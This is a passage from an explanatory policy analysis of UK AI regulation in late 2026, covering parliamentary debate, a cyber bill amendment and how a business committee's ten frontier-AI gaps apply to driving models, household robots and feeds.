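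On 14 September the human rights committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government's deadline to respond passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson did concede that the existing framework might not always be sufficient, and that OpenAI supported binding British rules for the few developers of the most capable models.

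Narayan was less keen, saying he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a technology lawyer thought this overstated the law. A developer who copies material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright would restrain the example model even less, because a driving company can record its own road video.

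The government shifted its position again a few days later, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address AI incidents, near misses and loss of control. They tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose mildly, as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, and says consultation and detailed rules will follow.

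Smith (2026) is much more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refused. A developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause.

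If that description is accurate, the clause differs from both a compute threshold and an ordinary sector rule. It might cover a small specialized model that balances the electricity grid, because an essential service depends on it, but not a robotaxi's much larger model, unless ministers or the detailed rules treated the taxi service as essential. That would be a fairly sensible way to find models whose failure could hurt many people, but it would miss the example model during training, when it has no customers.

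The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament. Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, in which the prime minister told MPs on 30 November about a letter from AISI. The letter warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Both concerns have little to do with a model that only steers and brakes a vehicle.

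On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended the sector approach, saying that dealing with AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The Automated Vehicles Act imposes a government check of this kind on cars, so he can't be objecting to approval in every field.

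### The ten gaps

The business committee published its list of ten gaps on 18 November. It defined frontier AI as able to "serve many purposes, rather than solely perform a specific task", so it wasn't writing about the example model. The table compares each gap with the British law that already covers specialized models.

| Gap | Does it concern specialized models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Feeds more than cars | Officials can compare a car with a careful driver, but there is no accepted safe level of harm from a feed |
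| Legal powers to get access to models | Yes, before a product exists | Ofcom can test a working feed, but a vehicle authority has no clear power over a model still in training |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Mainly robots | The government will approve self-driving cars, while the makers of most robots assess their own products |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Only for theft | A driving model can't break out of a test and hack another company |
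| Safety evidence before release | Mainly robots | Car companies must supply it for approval, and platforms must assess major changes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Duties to report accidents and dangerous products can miss a near miss or stolen weights |
| A power to stop deployment | Hardly | Authorities can suspend cars and recall robots, and a court can block a platform |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Yes | Nobody can recall the published weights of a driving or biological model |
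| Liability and redress | Robots and feeds more than cars | A motor insurer must normally pay the victim of a self-driving car first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | A driving company's engineers may see a dangerous fault in simulation long before the public does |

For cars, the new law will fill most of the gaps the committee found for general-purpose models. A government with a working approval system doesn't need a second body to decide whether a car is safe enough. The remaining gaps mostly concern the time before the company applies for approval, when someone could steal the weights or an employee might want to report a concealed fault.

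Oversight of household robots is weaker, because no British law requires approval for them as the 2024 Act does for cars. Suppose a company sells 50,000 humanoids whose model was never tested around toddlers. The company must make sure the robots are safe, but OPSS would probably not see the safety evidence until after an accident. Ministers could require an independent check under the 2025 Act, without a frontier AI law.

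Liability is also unsettled for robots. Britain's main product-liability statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear how far it covers software that a company sells or updates separately from a device. The Law Commission is reviewing the statute. In October the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should pay for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. A small care home that rents a robot could be in this position.

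The regulatory gap on model releases that can't be undone matters most for biological models. By contrast, if somebody used a published driving model to build an unsafe car, the vehicle authority could still keep the car off the road.

### Whether a stricter law would cost Britain access

Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds's main argument was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated them by law. American and Chinese companies develop most of these models. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that rules were of little use to a country with nobody to regulate. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator.

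There is some evidence of delay. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The AI Act can't be responsible for all of the four-point difference, because the EU also has strict privacy and competition laws. Britain had delays even though it had no frontier AI law. A delay of a few weeks would be annoying for a software company and more serious for a hospital that needed the newest model to repair its cyber defences.

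Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so the argument that developers might skip it has some force. The argument is stronger against a demanding British law that differed from everyone else's than against one that asked for documents developers already prepare for California or Brussels.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. OpenAI's support for binding rules also suggests that at least one leading developer wouldn't leave over a modest law, though a company may support regulation in general but oppose the details. The officials' fear about AISI is also an argument for legislation. If companies might stop cooperating because Parliament created a regulator, Britain's knowledge of the most dangerous models depends heavily on those companies' goodwill.

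The argument about access hardly applies to driving. A company can offer a language model to British customers from a data centre abroad, but a robotaxi company needs cars on British streets and the government's permission to run them. Britain also has its own developer of driving models, Wayve, in London. If a foreign company refused to show how its cars performed, the government could keep them off the road, and passengers would still have other taxis.
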